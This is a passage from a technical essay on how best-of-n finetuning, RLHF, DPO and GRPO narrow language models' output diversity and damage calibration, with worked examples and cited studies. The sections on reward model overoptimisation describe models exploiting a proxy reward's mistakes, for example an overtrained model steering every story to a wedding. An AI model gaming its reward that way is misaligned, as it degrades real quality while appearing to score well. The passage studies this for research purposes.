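The bias also affects finetuning on top-rated samples, because it helps decide which samples are top-rated. Suppose A, B and C are equally good and D and E are bad. With any positive $\alpha$, however small, the good responses rank in the order B, C, A. The best of four draws is B 63 per cent of the time and A 7 per cent, so B becomes about nine times as likely as A. RLHF with a bias one fifth the size of $\beta$ would raise the ratio only to 2.6. Best-of-n selection can therefore be more sensitive than RLHF to a small bias, because a tiny difference in score affects a ranking as much as a large one. In practice, other small differences in score would often outweigh such a slight bias.

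Filtering on individual people's ratings has a weaker effect. If raters give B top marks 60 per cent of the time and A 50 per cent, the kept samples contain B 2.64 times as often as A.

The supervised loss does not itself favor typical text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised finetuning can leave a model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and dataset. It also points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can contain typicality bias, and that collecting more preference data doesn't remove this bias.

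We can't tell from votes alone how large a shared bias is. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves this for a model in which each rater has a personal bias towards a certain kind of response. If the reward for that kind goes up by some amount and every rater's bias goes down by the same amount, the predicted votes don't change. We can therefore learn from the votes how raters differ from one another, but not whether the taste they share reflects quality. HelpSteer's correctness ratings help because they add some outside information about quality.

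Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse. This bias predicts that a model will collapse onto responses its reference model already favoured, but some of the best-known cases don't fit that prediction. For example, the integers that text-davinci-002 preferred seemed unrelated to the preferences of either base model. Raters also can't explain the narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3 after supervised finetuning on other models' outputs. That narrowing depended on how broad the data were.

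### From a small majority to near-certainty

Raters often disagree, and a model can lose the minority's view even if nobody is biased. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse, in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. In the paper's first example, raters split 51 to 49 between two responses. An accurate reward model scores the majority's choice slightly higher, and a language model that maximises this score without a penalty gives the majority's choice every time.

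Their example prompt is a request to suggest a drink, and the possible answers are coffee and tea. Suppose the reference model suggests each half the time and 60 per cent of raters prefer coffee. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds for coffee are 1.5 to 1. KL-penalised RLHF raises these odds to the power $1/\beta$, so at $\beta=0.05$ they become $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1. The table shows how often a perfectly trained model would suggest coffee for three sizes of majority.

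| Use of the votes | 51% prefer coffee | 55% prefer coffee | 60% prefer coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on each rater's choice between the two | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| RLHF, β = 0.05 | 69% | 98% | 99.97% |
| Finetuning on the reward model's best of 4 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Finetuning on the reward model's best of 16 | 99.998% | 99.998% | 99.998% |
| Reinforcement learning with no penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% |

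Supervised finetuning appears at both ends of the table, depending on how developers select the samples. If they keep the winner of each vote, the minority's choices stay in the training data. If they first combine the votes into a reward model and then keep its top-ranked samples, tea stays in the data only when all the draws happen to be tea, because coffee ranks first however small its majority. For a 51 per cent majority, best-of-16 finetuning therefore removes the minority's choices more completely than RLHF with a typical penalty.

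Each method reproduces the raters' split only under narrow conditions. Xiao and colleagues show that KL-penalised RLHF does so if $\beta=1$ and the reference model gives all answers equal probability. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer coffee to tea. If the reference model suggests tea 90 per cent of the time, the target at $\beta=1$ suggests coffee only 14 per cent of the time. Finetuning on the winners of individual votes reproduces the split if every comparison pairs a coffee answer with a tea answer. If developers instead compare random pairs from a reference model that suggests each drink equally often, half the pairs show the same drink twice, and coffee makes up only 55 per cent of the kept samples. With more than two answers, even comparing every pair of different answers equally often doesn't generally reproduce the split. If one of three answers beats each of the others two times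 in three, its Bradley-Terry share is 50 per cent, but it wins only 44 per cent of all comparisons.

Xiao and colleagues mainly study the bias that comes from the reference model, which remains even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. They generated random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that differences in length explain part of the reference model's imbalance, since every extra token makes a text less probable. The result doesn't show that minority opinions disappear, because a model can recommend tea half the time, in many different wordings, even if one particular sentence in favour of tea is a million times less likely than one in favour of coffee.

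Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus so that the model's outputs would match the raters' split. The first version often produced unreadable text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, reached about 2,340, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. This happened because nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model never learned to score them low enough. The reference model's uneven probabilities are therefore needed to keep the text readable, even though they also introduce bias. A second version applied the entropy bonus only to responses that the reference model rated as reasonably likely. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 per cent in Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent in OPT-1.3B.

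Developers may not want to reproduce the split in raters' preferences. Xiao and colleagues limit that aim to questions of opinion or taste, since a model that gave the wrong capital of France as often as raters do would not be useful. Developers also can't decide whether to reproduce the split from the votes alone. A 60 per cent majority for coffee could mean that three fifths of people always want it or that everyone slightly prefers it, and the Bradley-Terry score is the same in both cases. Comparisons of single responses also don't show whether raters would like the same answer every time.

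The opposite problem arises when judges nearly all agree. If almost every judge notices a small improvement to an excellent answer, the improved answer scores much higher even though it is only slightly better. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which such an improvement raises the probability of one response relative to the other by a factor of about ten. With a transformed reward that levels off once a response is good, the factor is 1.01. In cases like this, much of RLHF's narrowing comes from treating how widely judges agree that a response is better as a measure of how much better it is.

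### Mistakes in the reward model

In an early OpenAI experiment, researchers trained a GPT model on a reward that nobody would endorse, which was how positive another model scored the sentiment of its text. They trained it too far, and every story it continued moved to a wedding party, whatever the prompt. Usually the transition made sense, but at least once the model ended the story and started another about a wedding. After janus corrected the claim about text-davinci-002 in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, this experiment remained as evidence that RLHF can also cause collapse.

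The sentiment model probably scored weddings higher than other happy events. A rater who wanted cheerful stories could have been satisfied with a reunion or a good harvest. This reduced across-input diversity, because one ending suited every prompt. A scoring error that favours a different odd phrase for each prompt would instead reduce per-input diversity.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much such errors reduce quality. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. They used its labels on 100,000 comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and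 later fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern they call overoptimisation.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores fitted two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a_1-b_1 d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a_2-b_2\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy model. Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so their gold scores fell less. The researchers fitted the first curve to data with up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000 draws, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

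At equal KL divergence, best-of-n sampling gained more and overoptimised more than PPO, which needed far more KL divergence to get the same effects. The target can't explain this difference, because the tilted distribution has the highest average proxy score possible at its KL divergence, so best-of-n can't outperform a model that has reached it. Some of PPO's KL divergence must have come from changes that didn't raise the score, such as changes of wording. Most of these runs had no KL penalty, and adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence. But the penalty didn't improve the gold score, and its effect was much like that of stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

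At equal proxy scores, however, the two methods had similar gold scores, and PPO's eventually peaked higher. PPO therefore isn't simply better at exploiting the reward model's mistakes. But it moves further from the starting model to reach a given proxy score, which leaves more room for side effects on diversity. Gao and colleagues didn't measure diversity. Their experiment also leaves out raters' mistakes and biases, because the gold model stands in for human judgement.

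*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, which don't use PPO. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for the preference for long answers, a known weakness, didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so fixing one error can leave others for training to exploit.

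### How far each method can move a model

One round of finetuning on best-of-n samples can make a response, or a whole class of responses, at most about $n$ times as likely. Suppose the reference model ends one story in a thousand with a wedding and the reward model ranks weddings above everything else. A model that exactly imitates the best-of-16 samples then ends 1.6 per cent of its stories with a wedding. The reward model's mistake is the same as in OpenAI's experiment, but few readers would notice it. A real model could exceed the limit if developers finetune it for many passes on a few winning samples.

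RLHF has no such limit. At $\beta=0.05$, a lead of 0.58 points in reward is enough to make weddings 99 per cent of the target distribution. Training can reach that target gradually because each update starts from the model the last one produced. Stories first become happier, then more of them include parties, and weddings that were once too rare to sample begin to appear and earn rewards. A one-in-a-million response becomes common after its probability doubles twenty times. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching very locally around the initial model, but found that under PPO without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from that model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

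RLHF doesn't always use this freedom. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues agree with Yue and colleagues in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) that, on tasks with checkable answers, reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on solutions the model can already find easily. Raising a success rate from 90 to 100 per cent increases the average reward as much as raising it from 0 to 10, and is usually much easier. A learned reward can move a model further from its original distribution if it keeps rising as the text gets stranger, which isn't possible for a reward with a maximum of 1.

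Repeated finetuning soon removes the limit too. If each round finetunes the latest model on the best of 16 of its own draws, the share of stories with weddings rises from 1.6 per cent after the first round to 23 per cent after the second and 98 per cent after the third. So a supervised loss offers little protection against a mistaken reward model once developers reuse that reward model for several rounds.

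Collecting new human comparisons between rounds can help, because raters then see the weddings and can mark them down. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by $b_2\,d\log k$. This assumes that their curve for reinforcement learning holds in every round. New comparisons don't correct typicality bias this way, because the new raters are likely to share it.

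## What does each method do to calibration?

When a question has one right answer, narrowing the output distribution can damage calibration as well as variety. A model that gives the same answer nearly every time assigns it a probability near 1, even if that answer is often wrong. Cross-entropy finetuning has its lowest loss when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data, whereas the expected reward in reinforcement learning is highest when the model always gives the most likely answer. But the frequencies in preferred samples can differ from those in the world, so finetuning on them can make a model overconfident too.

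### Cross-entropy and expected reward

Suppose a model can't tell the yes-or-no questions in a certain group apart, and "yes" is the right answer to 80 per cent of them. If developers finetune the model on the right answers and it gives "yes" a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.8\log q-0.2\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q=0.8$, where it is 0.50 nats. It rises to 0.61 at $q=0.94$ and 0.93 at $q=0.99$, because the model then gives very little probability to "no", which is right a fifth of the time. A scoring rule is called proper if the true probability gets the best average score, as it does here.

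Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 80 per cent of a set of questions, and the model answers "yes" to each with probability $q$. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is $0.8q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+0.6q$, which is highest at $q=1$. A calibrated model, with $q=0.8$, answers 68 per cent of the questions correctly when sampled at temperature 1, while a model that always says "yes" gets 80 per cent. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the sampled answers more accurate, but the model's probability for "yes" no longer reflects that "yes" is wrong a fifth of the time.

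### Calibration to the selected samples

If the correct answer is "yes" for 80 per cent of a set of questions, and a calibrated model answers "yes" to each with probability 0.8, then 64 per cent of its samples are a correct "yes" ($0.8\times0.8$) and 4 per cent are a correct "no" ($0.2\times0.2$). Preferred-sample finetuning on all the correct samples therefore uses a dataset in which $0.64/0.68$, or 94 per cent, of the answers are "yes". A model that fits this dataset perfectly is calibrated to the selected samples but overconfident by 14 percentage points on the original questions. This happens because each "yes" question contributes, on average, four times as many correct samples as each "no" question.

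Developers can avoid this by drawing answers to each question until one is correct and keeping only that one. Every question then counts once, so "yes" makes up 80 per cent of the data. If they stop after four draws, they find no correct answer for 41 per cent of the "no" questions, and "yes" rises to 87 per cent of the data.

The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the starting odds of 4 to 1 by $e^{0.6/\beta}$, since "yes" earns 0.6 more than "no" on average. The table shows the target probability of "yes" for each kind of training, where the correct value is always 0.80.

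| Training | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.80 |
| Finetuning on one correct sample per question, unlimited draws | 0.80 |
| Finetuning on one correct sample per question, at most four draws | 0.87 |
| Finetuning on all correct samples | 0.94 |
| Three rounds of finetuning on all correct samples | 0.996 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | 0.999 |
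| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | 1.00 |

Whether finetuning keeps calibration therefore depends on the selection rule. One round on pooled samples has about the same effect as reinforcement learning at $\beta=0.5$, and each further round multiplies the odds of "yes" by four. Keeping one correct sample per question, with unlimited draws, gives a probability of 0.80 for "yes" after every round, and would also return an overconfident model to 0.80.

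This works only when developers can check the answers. If raters accept a common misconception, a model finetuned on the accepted samples becomes confident in it, regardless of the sampling rule.

### Calibration in base models

Pretraining also uses cross-entropy, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how this could produce calibrated answers. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time when its confidence is 70 per cent, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume that pretraining finds such simple improvements, but have only partial proofs that it does.

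When an answer is longer than one token, researchers have to add up the probabilities of its different wordings. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) calls calibration of these totals semantic calibration, to distinguish it from next-token calibration. To lower the total probability of "Paris", a model has to adjust the probability of every sentence that names Paris, starting from the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect semantic calibration only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is easier for a trivia question than for a long calculation.

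The test used 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Samples were grouped by meaning, and the largest group's share was taken as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including the small ones. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples disagreed with it.

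Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The study's abstract attributes this to reinforcement learning, but its most detailed comparison of training stages includes no reinforcement learning. It compares the base model Mistral-7B with a version after supervised instruction tuning and a version trained further with DPO. The supervised version was better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This supports the argument about cross-entropy, but the supervised version wasn't trained on its own preferred samples, and DPO isn't a policy-gradient method.

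OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement. It shows that the pretrained model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and that calibration was much worse after post-training. On the multiple-choice parts of professional and academic exams, both versions were equally accurate on average, which suggests that post-training changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge. OpenAI names RLHF as the finetuning method but gives no details of the training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the loss in calibration came from supervised finetuning and how much from reinforcement learning.

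### Repair by temperature

An earlier experiment at Anthropic suggested that the damage to calibration could be easy to reverse. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that an RLHF model looked very poorly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

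In the yes-or-no example, one temperature can nearly undo the training because the KL penalty preserves the differences between groups of questions. Suppose "yes" is the right answer 60, 80 and 95 per cent of the time in three groups. Starting from a calibrated model, reinforcement learning at $\beta=0.1$ raises the probabilities of "yes" to 0.917, 0.999 and 0.99999. A temperature of 5.3 divides all the log odds by 5.3, which brings the probabilities back to 0.61, 0.80 and 0.90. Without a penalty, the optimum is 1 for all three groups, and no temperature can recover the differences.

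Some current models need a much larger correction than Anthropic's did. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 600 multiple-choice questions. Its average confidence was 96 per cent, but it got 57 per cent right. With a temperature of about 10.5, fitted on half the questions, its calibration error on the other half was 0.07, compared with 0.39 for the unadjusted model.

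Developers normally need labelled questions to find the temperature that best calibrates a model. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* shows that they can avoid relabelling after each later round of training. They can instead choose the temperature at which the model's average entropy matches that of the calibrated starting model. In all but one of the training variants tested, this gave a calibration error within 0.01 of that from a temperature fitted to labels.

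A single temperature still can't correct a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) proposes a more flexible correction and reports that it helps most after RLHF. Changing the temperature also can't teach a model a distribution it hasn't learned. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) measured the distance between models' outputs and target distributions. For Qwen3-8B, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the distance from 0.32 to 0.25, while finetuning reduced it to between 0.12 and 0.14 without changing the temperature.

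### Supervised finetuning and GRPO on the same questions

Several studies from 2026 compare supervised finetuning with GRPO. In one, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on 500 labelled questions at a time. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the calibration error of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 16.8 to 6.0 percentage points after supervised finetuning but only to 14.8 after GRPO. Accuracy rose from 80.5 per cent to 81.3 after supervised finetuning and 83.8 after GRPO. At 83.8 per cent accuracy, a model that was completely certain of every answer would have a calibration error of 16.2 points, so the GRPO model was still close to certainty.

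This comparison changes the output format as well as the algorithm, because the supervised models learned to give the labelled answer straight away, while the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning first. Once a model has written "so the answer must be B", the next token is nearly certain to be B. If seven of ten reasoning samples end in B and three in C, the model may give the final letter a probability near 1 in all ten, even though its answers are split 70 to 30. Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 answers per question from the models before training and reached a similar conclusion: the final token only extracts the decision from the reasoning, so there were no well-calibrated samples for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

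GRPO can raise confidence further. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-8B's average confidence on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) comes closer to testing preferred-sample finetuning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps with each of three methods, using the same questions from several benchmarks. For grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA), they built the supervised data by sampling answers from the model itself until one was correct and keeping that one, the selection rule that gives 0.80 in the worked example.

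The table gives averages over seven tests. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised finetuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

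According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. However, calibration error fell under both, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment mainly shows that supervised finetuning can correct a model's overconfidence and that more GRPO does little to help.

The low error after supervised finetuning also doesn't come from preferred samples alone. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of right and wrong answers to judge whether an answer was correct, then measured its confidence by asking it to judge its own answers. For the other tests, the supervised model learned from the benchmarks' labels. So most of the result concerns training with cross-entropy on correct labels, and no study discussed here isolates the effect of preferred samples on calibration.

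The self-evaluation task does match the yes-or-no example closely. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for judging an answer correctly and used a very weak KL penalty. To maximise that reward, a model should say "yes" whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. Xie and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA answers into tenths by confidence, and five of these show the pattern:

| Tenth, from lowest confidence | Supervised: confidence | Supervised: share correct | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: share correct |
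|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Fourth | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Fifth | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Sixth | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Seventh | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

After GRPO, the model's confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as the share of correct answers passes one half. Before training, it jumped at about 30 per cent. GRPO therefore moved the threshold to the point that earns the most reward, but it did not make the probabilities between these extremes any more informative.

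Graded confidence is useful when checking an answer costs money. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. With the supervised model, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions that triggered a search from 2 to 84 per cent. At a threshold of 0.7, it searched on 58 per cent of questions and got 95 per cent of the accuracy gain from searching every time. With the original model, the share stayed between 25 and 31 per cent across that range, so developers had little control over the cost.

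### Repeated finetuning on a model's own answers

Ordinary training choices can make a model overconfident even when developers keep every sample. Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, finetuned it on all its answers, right or wrong, and repeated this for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed (57.3 to 56.7 per cent). But the final model's confidence was 4.9 percentage points too high when measured at the temperature that had calibrated the starting model. Accuracy also fell from 87 to 80 per cent on the 20 per cent of questions where the model was most confident.

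The average gradient is zero when a model trains on exact samples of its own output, so Sumit and colleagues looked for another cause of the change. They traced it to two common practices. They had trained on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer, and they had used top-p sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens. With both practices, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60 per cent between the first round and the fifth, but with neither it stayed flat at 0.29 nats per token. The entropy loss from sampling noise that Huang and colleagues describe was therefore too small to see here, although the version with neither practice was run with only one random seed.

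Calibration still changed in the version with flat entropy, which ended up 7 points underconfident on the multiple-choice test. When the researchers kept only the half of the answers the model was most confident in, overconfidence got worse, again with one seed.

These effects would add to the bias from pooling correct samples. Developers who want a model to stay calibrated during finetuning on preferred samples should therefore sample without truncation, make only one pass over the data and give each question equal weight.

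### Confidence stated in words

A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "probably" or "80 per cent sure", and this is separate from its token probabilities. In the yes-or-no example, a model could answer "probably yes" every time. Its output distribution would have no entropy, but readers who take "probably" to mean about 80 per cent would be correctly informed.

There is a good case that such a model is behaving as intended. Users who ask the same question want the best available answer, and telling a fifth of them "no" to keep the frequencies calibrated would not help them. On this view, a token probability only measures how often the model will choose a reply, and people should judge the model's confidence by what the reply says. This argument holds as long as the confidence stated in the reply matches the actual chance of being correct. If a model says "probably" both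 when that chance is 55 per cent and when it is 95 per cent, its wording is no longer a useful guide to its confidence. If its token probabilities have collapsed too, a single answer may contain no other signal of confidence.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 stated when asked were substantially better calibrated than its answer probabilities, even after temperature scaling. But stated confidence can still be far too high. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that RLHF models overstated their confidence on five datasets and that reward models scored high stated confidence too favourably.

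Raising the temperature doesn't fix overconfident wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models still used emphatic phrases more often than hedged ones at the maximum temperature. One public reward model also scored plain statements 5.9 points above hedged ones. At $\beta=1$, that gap multiplies the odds of the plain statement over the hedged one by about 360, so RLHF could remove most hedges even with a strong KL penalty.

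### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can include stated confidence in the reward. Damani and colleagues at MIT do this with a method called RLCR, which they describe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and receives

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. A model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. In the yes-or-no example, "yes, 80 per cent" earns 0.64 on average and "no, 20 per cent" earns 0.04. The optimum is the same reply every time with an accurate number attached, much like the model that always says "probably yes".

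The method would not work with the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, although both are proper. An answer with an even chance of being right would score $0.5-\log 2$, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0. By this calculation, a wrong answer scores higher whenever the best answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem and explains that the Brier score avoids it because its penalty never exceeds 1.

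Reinforcement learning with these rewards works better after supervised training for calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five such methods with and without a supervised first stage called CalibSFT. The first stage lowered average calibration error for all five and slightly raised average accuracy. For DCPO, one of the five, it reduced the error on a mathematics test from 29 to 9 percentage points. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, CalibSFT alone reduced the error from 47 to 25 points, but the model's confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.61.

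*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models trained with RLCR and DCPO. Their stated confidence clustered on a few values, which were the same for right and wrong answers. This can happen even when calibration error is low.

Other methods leave stated confidence out of the reward. Yaldiz and colleagues directly adjust the probability of the final answer token during reinforcement learning, which reduced calibration error by up to 9 points at about the same accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, however, reports that the earlier calibration methods it tested on Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards correct answers and adds a second reward that encourages samples to agree when they are right but not when they are wrong. Users can then judge the model's confidence by sampling several answers and seeing how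 many match.

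## Can the lost diversity be kept, and at what cost?

Developers can often repair a model's calibration by adjusting a single temperature, but diversity is harder to restore once training has removed it. Most remedies therefore change the training itself. Each remedy assumes a particular cause for the loss of diversity, so its results also test that assumption. The test is weak when a remedy simply flattens the output distribution, because flattening would raise diversity whatever the cause.

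### A gentler loss for supervised finetuning

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, attribute the drop in diversity to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose four candidates for the next token have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training text contains the third. One training step raises the third token's logit by 0.8 times the step size and lowers the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 times the step size. Reasonable alternatives lose probability along with bad ones, so training on "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely. If the example keeps coming up, this continues until the third token has all the probability.

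GEM moves probability to the training token only from the token the model currently ranks first, and stops once the training token ranks first. With small steps, the four probabilities end at about 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10, with the third token, the training token, slightly ahead. Always choosing the most likely token then gives the right one, but sampling at temperature 1 produces it only about 30% of the time.

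In actual training, GEM sharpens a copy of the model's distribution by raising it to the power $1/b$, where $b$ is a setting below 1, and compares that copy with the data. Training settles when the two match, so the model's target is the data distribution raised to the power $b$ and rescaled. If the data split 80 to 20 and $b=0.7$, the target is 73 to 27. A model trained this way on preferred samples would be more varied than the samples, but its probabilities would no longer match their frequencies.

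In models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, GEM performed about as well as cross-entropy on downstream tasks and gave more varied outputs. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 5 points higher in chat and 8 points higher in code generation when the model was allowed several attempts. It often needed half as many samples to match the other methods. These gains suggest that ordinary finetuning sharpens the output distribution more than the tasks require. They don't show that cross-entropy is the root cause, since a flatter target would also help if the data were too narrow.

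### Keeping the choice of subject from pretraining

Springer and colleagues blame the finetuning data, and their remedy leaves the loss on the response unchanged. They separate the kind of response, $z$, from its wording, and aim at

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}R(z\mid x)\,Q^{\star}(y\mid x,z)$$

where $R$ is the pretrained model's distribution over kinds of response and $Q^{\star}$ is the finetuned model's way of writing each kind. To make $z$ explicit, they put a short annotation before each pretraining document, giving details such as its topic, domain and main entities. During finetuning, the annotation comes between the prompt and the response, but the loss skips it. The model therefore learns how to write a response of each kind without learning how common each kind is in the finetuning data. When a user sends a prompt, the model first writes an annotation and then a response to fit it.

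On stories, this method closed about 85 per cent of the diversity gap between the finetuned and base models at 2.5 billion parameters. More finetuning examples made the stories more varied, the opposite of their effect in ordinary finetuning. This is better evidence than GEM's gains about what causes the loss of diversity, because the model still fitted the responses by cross-entropy. A serious drawback is that developers have to annotate documents before pretraining, so they can't apply the method to a finished model.

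If applied to preferred samples, the method would stop a model from learning which kinds of response the reward model had favoured. This would preserve variety when the reward model is biased, but it would also discard any sound preference for one kind over another. Springer and colleagues tested the method on instruction data, not preferred samples, so this is a prediction.

### Raising the reward of rare good responses

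In reinforcement learning, a stronger KL penalty is the obvious remedy, but it holds back the reward, and in Kirk and colleagues' experiments it even reduced diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead, because they hold that the usual target is itself too narrow. Their method, MARA, starts with a threshold $\tau$ for what counts as good. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor, $z$. It leaves rewards below the threshold alone and replaces the rest with

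$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The rarer a good response is, the larger its bonus. Substituting $\bar r$ into the tilted distribution shows why the bonus has this form:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\cdot e^{r(z)/\beta}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

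The result doesn't depend on $y$, so every good response has the same probability in the target. In the five-response example with 0/1 rewards and $\beta=0.5$, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while C's reward rises to 1.10 and A's to 1.39. The target probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.18, 0.39 and 0.32 to 0.30 each, and the total probability of bad responses falls from 12 to 9 per cent.

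MARA lowers the average score when good responses differ in quality. With scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 and $\beta=0.1$, its target still gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. The average score is 0.90, compared with 0.94 under the ordinary target. Raising the threshold preserves more quality but protects fewer alternatives.

Giving every string equal probability also doesn't give every idea equal probability. If 16 acceptable sentences recommend Paris and one recommends Lisbon, a model that matches the target will recommend Paris 16 times as often. Because the bonus grows as a text becomes less plausible, a reward model that wrongly accepts nonsense would do more harm than usual. Xiao and colleagues' entropy bonus produced unreadable text for a similar reason.

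GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved diversity without reducing quality, both in language models, on tasks with and without checkable answers, and in a model that designs molecules. It worked with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty, and neither penalty worked without it. This supports their claim that the shape of the target distribution matters more than the direction of the penalty.

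### Holding only the mix of correct answers

Huang and colleagues accept the reference model's mix of correct answers as the target and try to stop training from drifting away from it. An ordinary KL penalty does this inefficiently, because it has three parts. With $w$ and $w_\theta$ for the success rates before and after training, and plus and minus signs for the distributions over correct and wrong answers,

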